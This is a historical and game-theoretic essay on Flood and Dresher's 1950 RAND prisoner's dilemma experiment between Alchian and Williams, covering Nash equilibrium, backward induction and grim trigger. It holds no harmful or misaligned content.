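# Flood and Dresher's Experiment and the History of the Prisoner's Dilemma

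## The game, and the theory it was built to test

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players. Each can cooperate with the other or refuse to, which game theorists call defecting. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The game dates from January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row for pennies. That same month John Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, published a new definition of equilibrium, which implied what the players should do on every play. The players did not follow it, and both finished with more money than the equilibrium would have given them. Nash disagreed with Flood and Dresher about what this result meant, and the argument has continued since.

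### The dilemma in numbers

Game theorists write such a game as a payoff matrix, a table with a row for each of one player's moves, a column for each of the other's, and both players' payoffs in every cell. By custom the players are called Row and Column, and Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

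Each player gets R, the reward (here 3), when both cooperate, and P, the punishment (here 1), when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation (here 5), and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff (here 0). Other numbers would also work, provided that T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the basic argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, not the differences between them.

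If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they could get 3 each by both cooperating.

Game theory usually assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for the reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, each player needs to know only his or her own payoffs. The result is therefore hard to explain away by supposing that one player has misjudged the other.

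An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. By this definition, 3, 3 and both lopsided outcomes are efficient. The problem is that dominance leads to joint defection, the only inefficient outcome.

The dilemma can arise without criminals or even bad feeling. The encyclopedia entry gives the case of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each person values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 3, both caps together at 4 and no cap at 0. Keeping the cap then dominates giving it up, so both end up with the color they like less. Any exchange has this structure if each side can take what the other offers and give nothing in return.

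Some writers add to the definition that R must be at least the average of T and S. The numbers in the table meet it, since 3 is more than 2.5. The condition matters when the same two people play repeatedly, because without it they could earn more by taking turns to exploit each other than by cooperating every time.

The philosopher David Hume described the problem before game theory existed. In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he wrote of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by bringing in the two harvests together. But the farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once the neighbor's corn is in, so he leaves the neighbor to work alone. The neighbor does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other.

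Hume's farmers move in turn, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs in the table, the farmer who moves second does better by staying at home whether the first one helped (5 against 3) or not (1 against 0). The farmer who moves first has no dominant move. If the neighbor would return the favor, the first farmer gets 3 by helping and 1 by staying at home; if not, the first farmer gets 0 by helping and still gets 1 by staying at home. Hume's first farmer refuses because he expects no help in return, and he would help if he expected it, but in the prisoner's dilemma a player's best move is the same whatever that player believes the other will do.

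### What game theory could and could not do in 1949

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the founding text of game theory, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in 1944. It was most successful with two-person constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. (These are usually called zero-sum games when the payoffs add up to zero.) In the simplest case, matching pennies, two people each show a coin, and one wins a penny if the faces match while the other wins it if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee will lose, so it makes sense to choose heads or tails at random with equal chances, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Game theorists call a rule like this, which assigns a probability to each move, a mixed strategy. Von Neumann proved, in his main theorem, that every two-person constant-sum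 game with finitely many moves has an amount that one player can guarantee winning on average, whatever the opponent does, and that the opponent can guarantee losing no more than that on average.

For other games, von Neumann and Morgenstern supposed that players could talk, strike bargains and rely on someone to enforce them, and asked which coalitions would form and how their members might divide the proceeds. On this approach, if payoffs can change hands, Row and Column will agree to cooperate and collect 6 between them, the largest total in the table. Each can be sure of at least 1 by defecting, so neither will accept less. Beyond that, the theory does not specify how they divide the 6. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to settle the division, giving the price of a used car as an example.

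Nash's theory did not need anyone to enforce agreements between players. In about a page, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined an equilibrium for games with any number of players and proved that one always exists. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only his or her own. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) treated the idea at greater length and contrasted it with the theory of coalitions, assuming that each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others."

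Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for equilibrium by having all the players announce their strategies at the same moment and seeing whether anyone wants to reconsider. If Row and Column both announce cooperation, each wants to switch, because defecting would raise their payoff from 3 to 5. If one announces cooperation and the other defection, the cooperator wants to switch, because defecting would raise their payoff from 0 to 1. If both announce defection, neither wants to switch, because cooperating would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. Joint defection is therefore the only equilibrium in the table. This also follows from dominance, since, as Nash observed, no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy.

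Few games have a dominant move for each player, and so the existence theorem was the real achievement. It says that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The proof in the 1951 paper starts from any set of strategies, good or bad, and applies a rule for adjusting them. For each move open to a player, work out how much more the player would earn by making that move for certain than by keeping to the present strategy, and count the gain as zero if there is none. Then revise the probability of the move:

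new probability = (old probability + gain) / (1 + the sum of that player's gains)

The rule makes moves that would have given a higher payoff more likely. If the table's two players start at joint cooperation, for example, Row would gain 2 by defecting, so Row's probability of defecting goes from 0 to (0 + 2)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. If they start at joint defection, neither would gain by switching, so their probabilities stay the same.

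So the rule changes nothing when the players are in equilibrium. Nash also needed the converse. Among the moves that a player's strategy uses, at least one earns no more than the strategy does as a whole, so its gain is zero. If any other move had a positive gain, the division in the formula would shrink the probability of the zero-gain move, and the rule would change the strategy. The points that the rule leaves unchanged are therefore exactly the equilibria. The rule is continuous, and the set of all possible mixed strategies is a solid region with no holes. A theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous rule carrying such a region into itself leaves at least one point fixed, and that point is an equilibrium.

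The theorem does not establish how many equilibria a game has or whether the players will like them. One of the small examples in Nash's 1951 paper gives both players 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. It has two equilibria in which the players match for certain and another in which both choose at random, and the definition alone gives no reason to expect any one of them. Another example, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, is a prisoner's dilemma, though Nash did not call it one. He recorded its single solution, in which each player loses 1, without remarking that both could have won 1.

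In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so every outcome is efficient, because neither player can be made better off without making the other worse off. Equilibrium and efficiency can conflict only when the players have some interests in common, and for such games the two theories available in 1950 gave different answers. In the table above, the players share 6 under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and get 1 each under Nash's. The theories do not contradict each other mathematically, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumes that agreements are enforceable and Nash's assumes that they are not. Nash's theory therefore applies to a game whose players may not talk, but observation was needed to find out whether real people in that position would behave as it predicted. According to Holt and Roth, who heard it from Nash, von Neumann was polite but unenthusiastic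 about the new approach.

### Why RAND had game theorists

RAND began as a project that the U.S. Army Air Forces set up at the Douglas Aircraft Company at the end of the Second World War to keep the civilian scientists who had worked on the war effort. Its first report, in May 1946, was a design for a satellite. RAND's *Our History* describes the early staff as mathematicians and engineers "determined to develop a science of war." RAND left Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit, keeping its Air Force contract.

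The interest in games grew out of wartime work on air combat, which the historian William Thomas traces in *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*. Ordinary weapons tests measured how well a gun hit a passive target. In 1937 L. B. C. Cunningham, who taught ballistics for the British Air Ministry, proposed modeling two sides firing at each other instead. Warren Weaver, who ran much of the American mathematical war effort, took up the idea, and a group at Columbia University used it to ask whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-caliber guns or four 20 mm ones. The .50-caliber guns did better under four of five assumptions about how vulnerable the aircraft were, but nobody took this as a final answer. Weaver valued the exercise for showing which missing facts would settle the choice, and Thomas argues that RAND's founders conceived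 its "systems analysis" in the same spirit.

RAND moved early from modeling two sides shooting at each other to game theory. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history by the professional society for operations research, reports that game theory was prominent on the first research agendas and that both von Neumann and Morgenstern were active consultants. John Williams, who headed the Mathematics Division, wrote a popular primer on the subject. Much of the early work was on the kind of game von Neumann had already analyzed, and Dresher co-wrote a 1948 RAND report on two-person zero-sum games. A duel between a fighter and a bomber is close to constant-sum, but a nuclear war that ruins both sides is far from it.

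People at RAND also thought about such a war in different ways. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists ran separate political-military simulations in the 1950s, in which the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back.

Flood came to game theory partly through cards. He arrived at Princeton from Nebraska in 1931 to study mathematics, and by his own account made more at all-night poker than he earned as an assistant. Von Neumann joined the table a couple of times and, Flood recalled, "was terrible." Flood also invented a card game, Goofspiel, that was popular there for a while. In an interview with Albert Tucker (Flood and Tucker 1985, *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s*), he credited the general atmosphere with drawing the students toward game theory. Tucker, a Princeton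 mathematician, had supervised Nash's thesis and had later given the dilemma its story about prisoners. During the war Flood was a civilian scientist at the War Department, where he sponsored research on subjects including game theory, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*. At RAND he wrote a game-theoretic study of area defense in 1948. Dresher, born in Poland in 1911, had a doctorate in algebra from Yale and had spent the war as a government statistician and then as a mathematical physicist. He joined RAND in 1948.

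Accounts differ slightly on what Flood and Dresher were trying to do. Holt and Roth say they set out to demonstrate that Nash's equilibrium would not necessarily predict behavior well, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they were asking whether players would learn to reach it. Their game had only one equilibrium, so there was a single prediction to check, and another outcome paid both players more, which gave them a reason to depart from the equilibrium. According to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), they expected the gap between equilibrium and cooperative earnings to make the game a demanding test.

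## The hundred plays of January 1950

Flood described the January 1950 experiment in *Some Experimental Games*, a RAND memorandum (RM-789) dated June 1952, and published an article under the same title in *Management Science* in October 1958. The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams, the head of RAND's Mathematics Division. Each man logged his comments as he played. William Poundstone's 1992 book *Prisoner's Dilemma* includes these comments (Truth on the Market, *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma*, 2008). They are the best evidence of what the two men thought they were doing.

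### The game in pennies

On each play Alchian chose a row and Williams chose a column. The payoffs were in cents, with Alchian's first:

| | Column 1 (Williams defects) | Column 2 (Williams cooperates) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 (Alchian cooperates)** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Row 2 (Alchian defects)** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Alchian gets more from row 2 than from row 1 whatever Williams does, 0 instead of −1 against column 1 and 1 instead of ½ against column 2. Williams gets more from column 1 than from column 2 whatever Alchian does, 2 instead of 1 against row 1 and ½ instead of −1 against row 2. Defection therefore dominates for both men. If both defect, Alchian gets 0 and Williams gets ½, less than the ½ and 1 they would get from row 1 and column 2. T, R, P and S are 1, ½, 0 and −1 for Alchian, and 2, 1, ½ and −1 for Williams. Both sets satisfy T > R > P > S, the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma,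 but the game is asymmetric because the two men's payoffs differ.

Williams earns half a cent more than Alchian whether both cooperate or both defect, so moving from joint defection to joint cooperation raises each man's pay by the same half cent a play. Players will think this fair if they compare gains, but not necessarily if they compare totals, since Williams earns twice as much as Alchian when both cooperate. Alchian can narrow the gap by defecting while Williams cooperates, which raises his own pay by half a cent and cuts Williams's by 2 cents.

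According to Roth, the two men communicated only their choices of row or column, and each received the sum of his payoffs over all 100 plays. They seem to have known both sets of payoffs, since Alchian complained in his log that Williams would not share. They also knew when the game would end, since both wrote about the last few plays.

Flood and Dresher paid in real money, which not every experimenter of the time did. In 1942 the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman had criticized an experiment in which people made imaginary choices among hats, coats and shoes, arguing that people cannot know how they would act in a situation that is not real. Paying people according to their choices answered this objection and later became the norm in experimental economics.

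Nash's theory predicted that both men would defect on all 100 plays. On the last play, a move can't affect later play, so both should defect. Since nothing done on the 99th play can change that, both should defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first play. Defection no longer dominates in the repeated game, because a move can now affect what the other player does later, but Roth notes that in every equilibrium both men still defect on every play. Alchian would then earn nothing and Williams 50 cents. If they cooperated every time, Alchian would earn 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

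### What the two men did

Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a page on the university's computer science site, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Together with the earnings, these counts fix how often each of the four outcomes occurred. If both men cooperated on *x* plays, then Alchian defected alone on 78 − *x* plays and Williams defected alone on 68 − *x*. In cents, Alchian's earnings were

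*x*/2 + (78 − *x*) − (68 − *x*) = *x*/2 + 10.

He earned 40 cents, so *x* is 60. The same calculation for Williams gives *x*/2 + 35, and his 65 cents also make *x* equal to 60. The full account is:

| Outcome | Plays | Alchian's cents | Williams's cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Alchian alone defected | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Williams alone defected | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | 7 |
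| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **65** |

Alchian at first expected both players to defect, and he defected himself. Williams saw the benefit of cooperating and tried it early, and after about ten plays both men were cooperating much of the time. Neither could explain his choices to the other, so Williams could teach Alchian only through his choice of column, cooperating to show what was possible and defecting when Alchian did not cooperate.

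A story told by the economist Barkley Rosser and reprinted by Econlib (2013) agrees with this. In Rosser's version, the mathematician cooperated first and Alchian was slow to respond, until the mathematician asked somebody, "What is the matter with this guy?" The story is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. Rosser also reported that the result upset Nash so much that he turned away from game theory, but Nash published his longer paper on equilibrium in 1951 and, with three others, wrote a paper on experimental games that came out of a 1952 conference in Santa Monica.

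Once cooperation had started, the two men quarreled over shares. Alchian defected from time to time because his payoff was smaller than Williams's, and Williams usually answered by defecting on the next play. In his log, Alchian wrote of Williams, "He won't share," and expected to be punished for trying to get more. Williams called Alchian "the stinker" and "a shady character" in his own log, complained that "He can't stand success," and resolved to teach him "the hard way." In *Fairness vs. Goodness* (2009), a short essay that quotes both logs, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sides with Williams. He interprets Alchian as thinking that roughly equal totals were the natural place to settle, and Williams as trying to enforce the outcome that earned the most for the two of them together.

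Alchian's position was more coherent than Williams allowed. One reader of the essay commented that in Alchian's place he would have defected once after every four joint cooperations. Over those five plays, Alchian would earn four half-cents and then 1 cent, while Williams would earn 4 cents and then lose 1, so each would gain 3 cents. Over 100 plays, each would have earned 60 cents, more than at the equilibrium. Alchian would also have done better than under full cooperation, but Williams would have earned 40 cents less, so he had good reason to resist. The two men were bargaining over which of several profitable arrangements to adopt, and could do so only through their moves in the game.

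The bargaining cost the pair 45 cents, since they took home $1.05 and full cooperation would have paid $1.50. Alchian lost 10 cents of this and Williams lost 35. But Alchian narrowed the gap between them to 25 cents, which would have been 50 under either full cooperation or the equilibrium.

Both men cooperated on every play from the 83rd to the 98th, after doing so on only 44 of the first 82. Their comments from this stretch show that both saw it would make sense to defect on the 100th play, when the other could no longer retaliate, and that Alchian worried about how to start defecting before Williams did. Alchian defected on the 99th play while Williams cooperated. According to the Stanford account, both defected on the 100th, but Wei Dai, another reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, read the log as showing that Williams cooperated even then. On either reading, the men followed backward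 induction only for a step or two from the end.

### How Flood and Dresher interpreted the result

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to choose Nash equilibrium strategies. They thought Flood's split-the-difference principle would better explain behavior in such games.

In the used-car sale, suppose a dealer would pay the owner $600 for the car and charge the buyer $800 for one just like it. The owner and the buyer both gain if they trade directly at any price between $600 and $800. If they split the difference and settle on $700, each is $100 better off than with the dealer.

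The same calculation can be made for the hundred plays, with joint defection replacing the dealer as each man's fallback. Joint defection gives Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Full cooperation gives them $1.50 together, a dollar more. Splitting that dollar equally brings Alchian to 50 cents and Williams to $1.00, exactly what full cooperation pays them, so no money would need to change hands afterward.

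The evidence against equilibrium play is strong, since the theory predicted 200 defections and the two men cooperated on 146 of their 200 moves. The evidence for splitting the difference is weaker. The pair's $1.05 is only slightly more than halfway from the 50 cents of the equilibrium to the $1.50 of full cooperation. Alchian's 40 cents is close to what the principle predicts for him, but Williams's 65 cents is closer to his equilibrium earnings. The comments raise a further difficulty, because Alchian spent much of the game protesting against the split that the principle recommends, comparing the players' totals rather than their gains.

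Flood was more cautious in the 1958 abstract, where he wrote that one of the experiments suggested that people who play the same game repeatedly tend to start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one, if there is one. This fits Alchian, who started by defecting and moved toward cooperation. But joint cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single play of the penny game, and Flood's description does not explain what would make it one in repeated play. Nash offered an answer in his reply to Flood and Dresher by treating the hundred plays as one long game.

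Flood and Dresher did not think they had solved the problem. Poundstone reports that both initially hoped somebody would "resolve" the dilemma with a better theory of non-zero-sum games, and that this never happened. Flood likewise wrote in *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* (1952) that non-constant-sum games remained unsolved in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, even for two players, although he thought some theoretical proposals handled the two-person case reasonably well.

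### Flood's other experiments

The 1958 article reports six experiments and analyses, including the penny game. Flood used them to find out whether the existing theories of games that are not constant-sum, chiefly von Neumann and Morgenstern's, described how people play and bargain. In most of them, the participants could talk and make deals, unlike Alchian and Williams. For the used-car sale and similar bargains, Flood asked whether the parties would divide the gain according to the split-the-difference principle, and he judged that the principle worked satisfactorily.

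Another part of the article deals with dividing five parcels of objects among five people who value them differently. These differences mean that people can gain from a good division. If Ann values a clock at $10 and a lamp at $4, and Ben values the clock at $4 and the lamp at $10, then giving Ann the clock and Ben the lamp gives each of them what they consider more than half of the total value. With five people and five parcels, two people may want the same parcel most, which makes it harder to call a division fair. Flood worked out a fair division for his case and discussed what would happen if some of the players formed a coalition.

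Flood also found that bargainers did worse than they could have when an outcome's value was hard to judge. This matters for tests of game theory, since a player who departs from the theory may simply have misjudged the payoffs. This is less of a concern in the penny game, because Alchian and Williams played for stated amounts.

In November 1952, a few months after the RAND memorandum, Flood proposed an experiment in *Testing Organization Theories* (Flood 1952) in which players could still disagree over shares but had no temptation to cheat. Two people would play 100 times without learning who the other was or what the other received. On each play, one of them, chosen at random, would propose one of four numbered alternatives, and the other could accept it, pass, or reject it and propose another. Passing would cost a tenth of a cent and rejecting two tenths, to imitate the discomfort people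 feel when they turn down a colleague's suggestion. When someone accepted, a referee would pay each player a cent or take one away, with probabilities that depended on the alternative.

Flood's four alternatives stand for the four cells of a payoff matrix, and their average payoffs are half those of the 1950 game. The players could do best as partners by choosing the alternative that corresponds to joint cooperation every time, which paid one an average of a quarter of a cent and the other half a cent. Since an accepted proposal settled both players' moves at once, neither could agree to cooperate and then defect. The inequality that had bothered Alchian remained. Flood planned to tell the players that both should come out ahead "if they get together properly," though one might profit more. He wrote that what they would do, or should do, if they could not pay each other on the side was an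 open question in game theory. He had already tried a crude version of this kind of experiment as one of the two subjects. He found it "surprisingly realistic," had real difficulty choosing, and felt that he and his partner ought to be able to communicate and cooperate.

Flood also studied how people learn to play when they do not know the payoffs. He borrowed a mathematical model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had fitted to the behavior of rats in learning experiments. After each trial, the model raises or lowers the probability of each choice depending on whether the last choice was rewarded. Flood called his version the "stat-rat" and had three people play against it in constant-sum games with three moves on each side. The players knew that their opponent was a mathematical model of a rat, but they did not know the payoffs. The stat-rat won 13 plays out of 19 against one person,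 20 out of 25 against another, and 10 out of 20 against the third. Flood acknowledged that these samples were too small to support a conclusion, and he went on to other designs. The trials did not test cooperation, because constant-sum games contain no dilemma, but they show that Flood wanted an account of how choices change with experience, which equilibrium theory did not provide.

### The limits of the evidence

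Flood reported the play of only one pair in detail. One pair can disprove the claim that people always play the equilibrium, but it cannot show how common cooperation is, or how much of their cooperation was due to the payoffs, the number of plays or the personalities of the two men. Flood would have needed to compare other pairs and other versions of the game to find that out. Roth calls the experiment exploratory and points out that Flood acknowledged its limitations in the opening paragraph of the 1958 article.

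The stakes were also tiny. Over the whole session, each man would have earned only 50 cents more from full cooperation than from the equilibrium. Psychologists who followed up the experiment at the end of the 1950s came to doubt whether payments so small had much more effect than imaginary ones. When there is little money to be made, a player may care more about coming out ahead or not being taken advantage of, and the comments in both logs suggest that Alchian and Williams cared about these things. If so, the payoffs in the matrix do not fully describe what the men wanted. A player who cared only about the difference between his own earnings and the other man's would see no advantage in joint cooperation, because that difference is half a cent whether both cooperate or both defect. For him, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Alchian clearly cared about his own earnings as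 well, because he cooperated on 68 plays, but the log does not show how much weight he gave to each concern.

Williams had game theorists working under him and wrote a primer on game theory. His expertise makes the result more persuasive in one respect, because ignorance of the theory is unlikely to explain why he did not play the equilibrium. But he and Alchian were also colleagues who could expect to deal with each other after the hundredth play, so they may have had reasons to cooperate that do not appear in the payoffs. Flood's plan to keep his later subjects anonymous would have removed this complication.

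The unequal payoffs make it harder to say why cooperation failed. In a symmetric game, a player who defects against a cooperating partner probably wants the extra money. Alchian also wanted to bring the totals closer together, so his 18 lone defections cannot all be attributed to temptation. The design does have an advantage. In a symmetric game, joint cooperation is both the profitable outcome and the equal one, so an observer cannot tell which attracted the players. Nash and his three co-authors made a similar point in the paper from the 1952 conference, and recommended asymmetric games for future experiments so that players would have no obviously fair settlement to fall back on. With Flood and Dresher's payoffs, equality and joint profit conflicted, and the two players disagreed about which mattered more.

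Nash objected that a hundred plays against the same opponent were not a hundred tests of his theory. He thought the result would have been quite different if the players had changed partners and learned nothing of one another's choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comment but wrote that it would not change their interpretation.

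## Nash's objection and what it anticipated

Flood and Dresher discussed their ideas with Nash, and he sent written comments on a draft of the 1952 memorandum. Flood printed ten sentences of them in a footnote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Roth reprints them in full. Flood and Dresher regarded the session as a hundred trials of a small game, but Nash thought it was a single trial of a very large one.

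### One game of a hundred moves

Nash wrote that the experiment "really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game." He added that an experimenter can treat a run of zero-sum games as independent trials. In matching pennies, for example, studying the earlier choices of a player who picks at random gives no advantage, and the players cannot reward each other for good behavior, since whatever one wins the other loses. In Flood and Dresher's game, both players could gain by cooperating, and each could use his next move to reward or punish the other's last one. Nash thought the results made this interaction obvious.

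In the large game, a strategy is a complete plan for responding to everything the other player might do. A player who plays once has two strategies. If he plays twice he has eight, because he needs a first move and a reply to each of the other player's two possible first moves (2 × 2 × 2). With three plays he has 128, and with ten the number of strategies has 308 digits.

Nash conceded that the only exact equilibrium of this game is still for both men to defect throughout. If a pair of strategies leads to some cooperation, there is a last play on which someone cooperates. Whoever cooperates there would earn more on that play by defecting. He could then defect to the end and earn at least P on each remaining play, which is all he would have earned anyway. He therefore gains by changing his strategy, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

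An equilibrium does not require both players to plan unconditional defection. Alchian could plan to defect throughout, except that he would cooperate on the hundredth play if Williams had cooperated on the other 99. Williams would lose far more by cooperating 99 times than he would gain from that reward, so both men would still defect on every play, and their strategies would be an equilibrium. But if Williams did cooperate 99 times, Alchian would have no reason to cooperate on the last play. Game theorists exclude such plans by requiring strategies to be in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, a condition called subgame perfection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives constant defection as the only equilibrium that meets this condition when the players know the number of rounds.

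### Grim trigger

Nash then described another pair of strategies, in which Alchian and Williams each cooperate until the other defects, and from then on always defect. Game theorists now call this strategy grim trigger. Nash wrote that the pair is an equilibrium in a game with "an indeterminate stop point," or in an infinite game "with interest on utility." His published comment doesn't include the calculation, which takes only a few lines.

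The discount factor *d* is the value now of one cent to be paid on the next play. If the game may stop at any time, *d* is the probability that there will be another play. If the game goes on forever and money earns interest at a rate *r* per play, *d* is 1/(1 + *r*).

Suppose the other player follows grim trigger. Cooperating on every play is then worth

R + *d*R + *d*²R + … = R/(1 − *d*).

A player who defects gets T once, and the other player defects from then on. The best reply to constant defection is to defect too, since P is more than S, so defecting is worth

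T + *d*P + *d*²P + … = T + *d*P/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives R ≥ T − *d*(T − P), which rearranges to

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For Alchian, the right-hand side is (1 − ½)/(1 − 0), or 1/2. For Williams, it is (2 − 1)/(2 − ½), or 2/3. Waiting to defect later does not change the condition, because the rest of the game is the same at every play as long as both men have cooperated. Nash's pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium of Flood's game whenever *d* is at least 2/3.

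Williams needs to care more about the future because he gains more by defecting. Alchian gains an extra half cent by defecting, which then costs him half a cent on every later play, so the threat is enough to deter him if he expects at least one more play on average. Williams gains a whole cent and also loses half a cent a play, so he must expect at least two more. These conditions are easy to meet. In a game with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each play, which lasts 100 plays on average, either man would lose an expected 49½ cents by defecting, for an immediate gain of a cent or less.

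The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow*, points out that the threat is credible, because constant defection by both players is an equilibrium and neither would want to call off the punishment. He also calls Nash's account a "how possibly" explanation of cooperation. The calculation shows that rational players can cooperate in the endless game, but not that they will, because constant defection is an equilibrium there too.

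### A known last play

Alchian and Williams knew that the hundredth play would be the last, so grim trigger was not an exact equilibrium for them, though Nash called it "very nearly" one. If Williams follows grim trigger and Alchian first defects on play *k* and keeps defecting, Alchian earns half a cent on each of the first *k* − 1 plays, 1 cent on play *k* and nothing afterward, for a total of (*k* + 1)/2 cents. If the roles are reversed, Williams earns (*k* − 1) + 2 + (100 − *k*)/2, or 51 + *k*/2 cents.

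| First defection | Alchian's cents | Williams's cents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 |
| Play 100 | 50½ | 101 |
| Play 99 | 50 | 100½ |
| Play 98 | 49½ | 100 |
| Play 50 | 25½ | 76 |
| Play 1 | 1 | 51½ |

Each man does best by defecting only on the last play. This gains Alchian half a cent and Williams a cent, in each case 1 percent of what he would earn by cooperating throughout.

These small gains are enough to start the backward induction that undoes cooperation among perfectly calculating players. In a 1986 paper, the economist Roy Radner worked out how much a player risks by ignoring this argument. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Daniel Friedman and Oprea, 2012) explains and uses his analysis. Suppose each man follows grim trigger up to some play of his choosing and defects after that. His best reply is to stop cooperating one play before the other man does. But if he plans to cooperate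 through play 99 and the other stops earlier, he misses only one chance to defect against a cooperator and gets the sucker's payoff once. The loss is at most (T − R) + (P − S), which with Flood's payoffs is 1½ cents for Alchian and 2½ for Williams. A man who defects from the start against someone who would have cooperated through play 99 gives up 49 cents.

Half a cent is also what Alchian gains by defecting against a cooperator in a single play, so one might object that if it is too little to matter in the long game, it should not matter in the short one either. Radner measured gains as an average per play, which makes half a cent negligible over a hundred plays, but Skyrms notes that this average grows as the plays run out. For Alchian it is 0.005 cents a play at the start, 0.05 with ten plays left and half a cent on the last. Radner dealt with this by requiring that strategies be close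 to the best available from every point in the game onward. Players can then cooperate while many plays remain and stop near the end, and Alchian and Williams did much the same.

### The Hangman's Paradox

Nash gave a reason for expecting people to settle for something close to an equilibrium. A hundred trials, he wrote, are so many that "the Hangman's Paradox cannot possibly be well reasoned through." In the paradox, a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang at noon on one of the next five weekdays and will not know which day until the hangman comes. The prisoner reasons that it cannot be Friday, because by Thursday afternoon he would know. Thursday is then the last possible day, so the same reasoning rules it out, and then Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday. He concludes that he will not hang, but the hangman comes on Wednesday and surprises him, as the judge said.

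In backward induction, the hundredth play has the same role as Friday in the unexpected hanging paradox. Without a known last play, the argument cannot start. The condemned prisoner's reasoning must go wrong somewhere, since he does hang. Nash accepted the conclusion of backward induction as mathematics but doubted that people would act on it. He expected them to play roughly as if they did not know when the game would end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and perhaps a few earlier "sallies" to test the opponent.

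Length alone seems a weak reason for this, because the argument repeats a single step, and anyone who understands the step can see where it ends. Alchian and Williams both saw that defecting on the hundredth play made sense. It was harder for each to judge how far back the other would take the argument, because if one man stops after a step or two, the other does better to cooperate until nearly the end. Nash's sentence could mean that people cannot follow the reasoning or that they cannot count on each other to follow it, but only the second meaning fits players as expert as these.

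### Too little cooperation

Nash also thought the two men had played badly. He found it striking how inefficiently they collected the available rewards and added, "One would have thought them more rational." He was complaining that they had cooperated too little, whereas Flood and Dresher had found that they cooperated more than his equilibrium allowed.

The pair earned 45 cents less than they would have by always cooperating. Alchian's 18 lone defections account for 27 cents of that loss, the 14 joint defections for 14, and Williams's 8 lone defections for 4. Alchian gained nothing by defecting alone if Williams defected on the next play. If Alchian defected again too, he lost the half cent he had just gained. If he went back to cooperating, he ended up a cent worse off than if both had kept cooperating. His lone defections therefore make more sense as part of the quarrel over shares than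 as a way to earn money.

The men did not follow Nash's strategy either. Alchian started by defecting, and if Williams had answered with grim trigger, the 60 joint cooperations could not have happened. Williams usually punished a defection on the next play but was willing to cooperate again later. Skyrms observes that many milder punishments can also sustain cooperation. In the penny game, one play of joint defection cancels what Alchian gains by defecting while Williams cooperates, and two plays cancel what Williams gains by doing the same to Alchian.

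### Changing partners

Nash ended his comment by proposing a better experiment, in which various players would take turns against one another and learn each other's choices only after all the trials. The results, he wrote, would then have been "quite different."

Withholding the choices matters more than rotating the players. Players who learn nothing until the end cannot react to earlier choices, so defection would dominate on each play even with a fixed partner. Rotation alone would be less reliable in a small group, since a defector might meet the same people again or suffer when his victims defected against others. Rotation does help in another way, by making it harder for two people to see themselves as partners.

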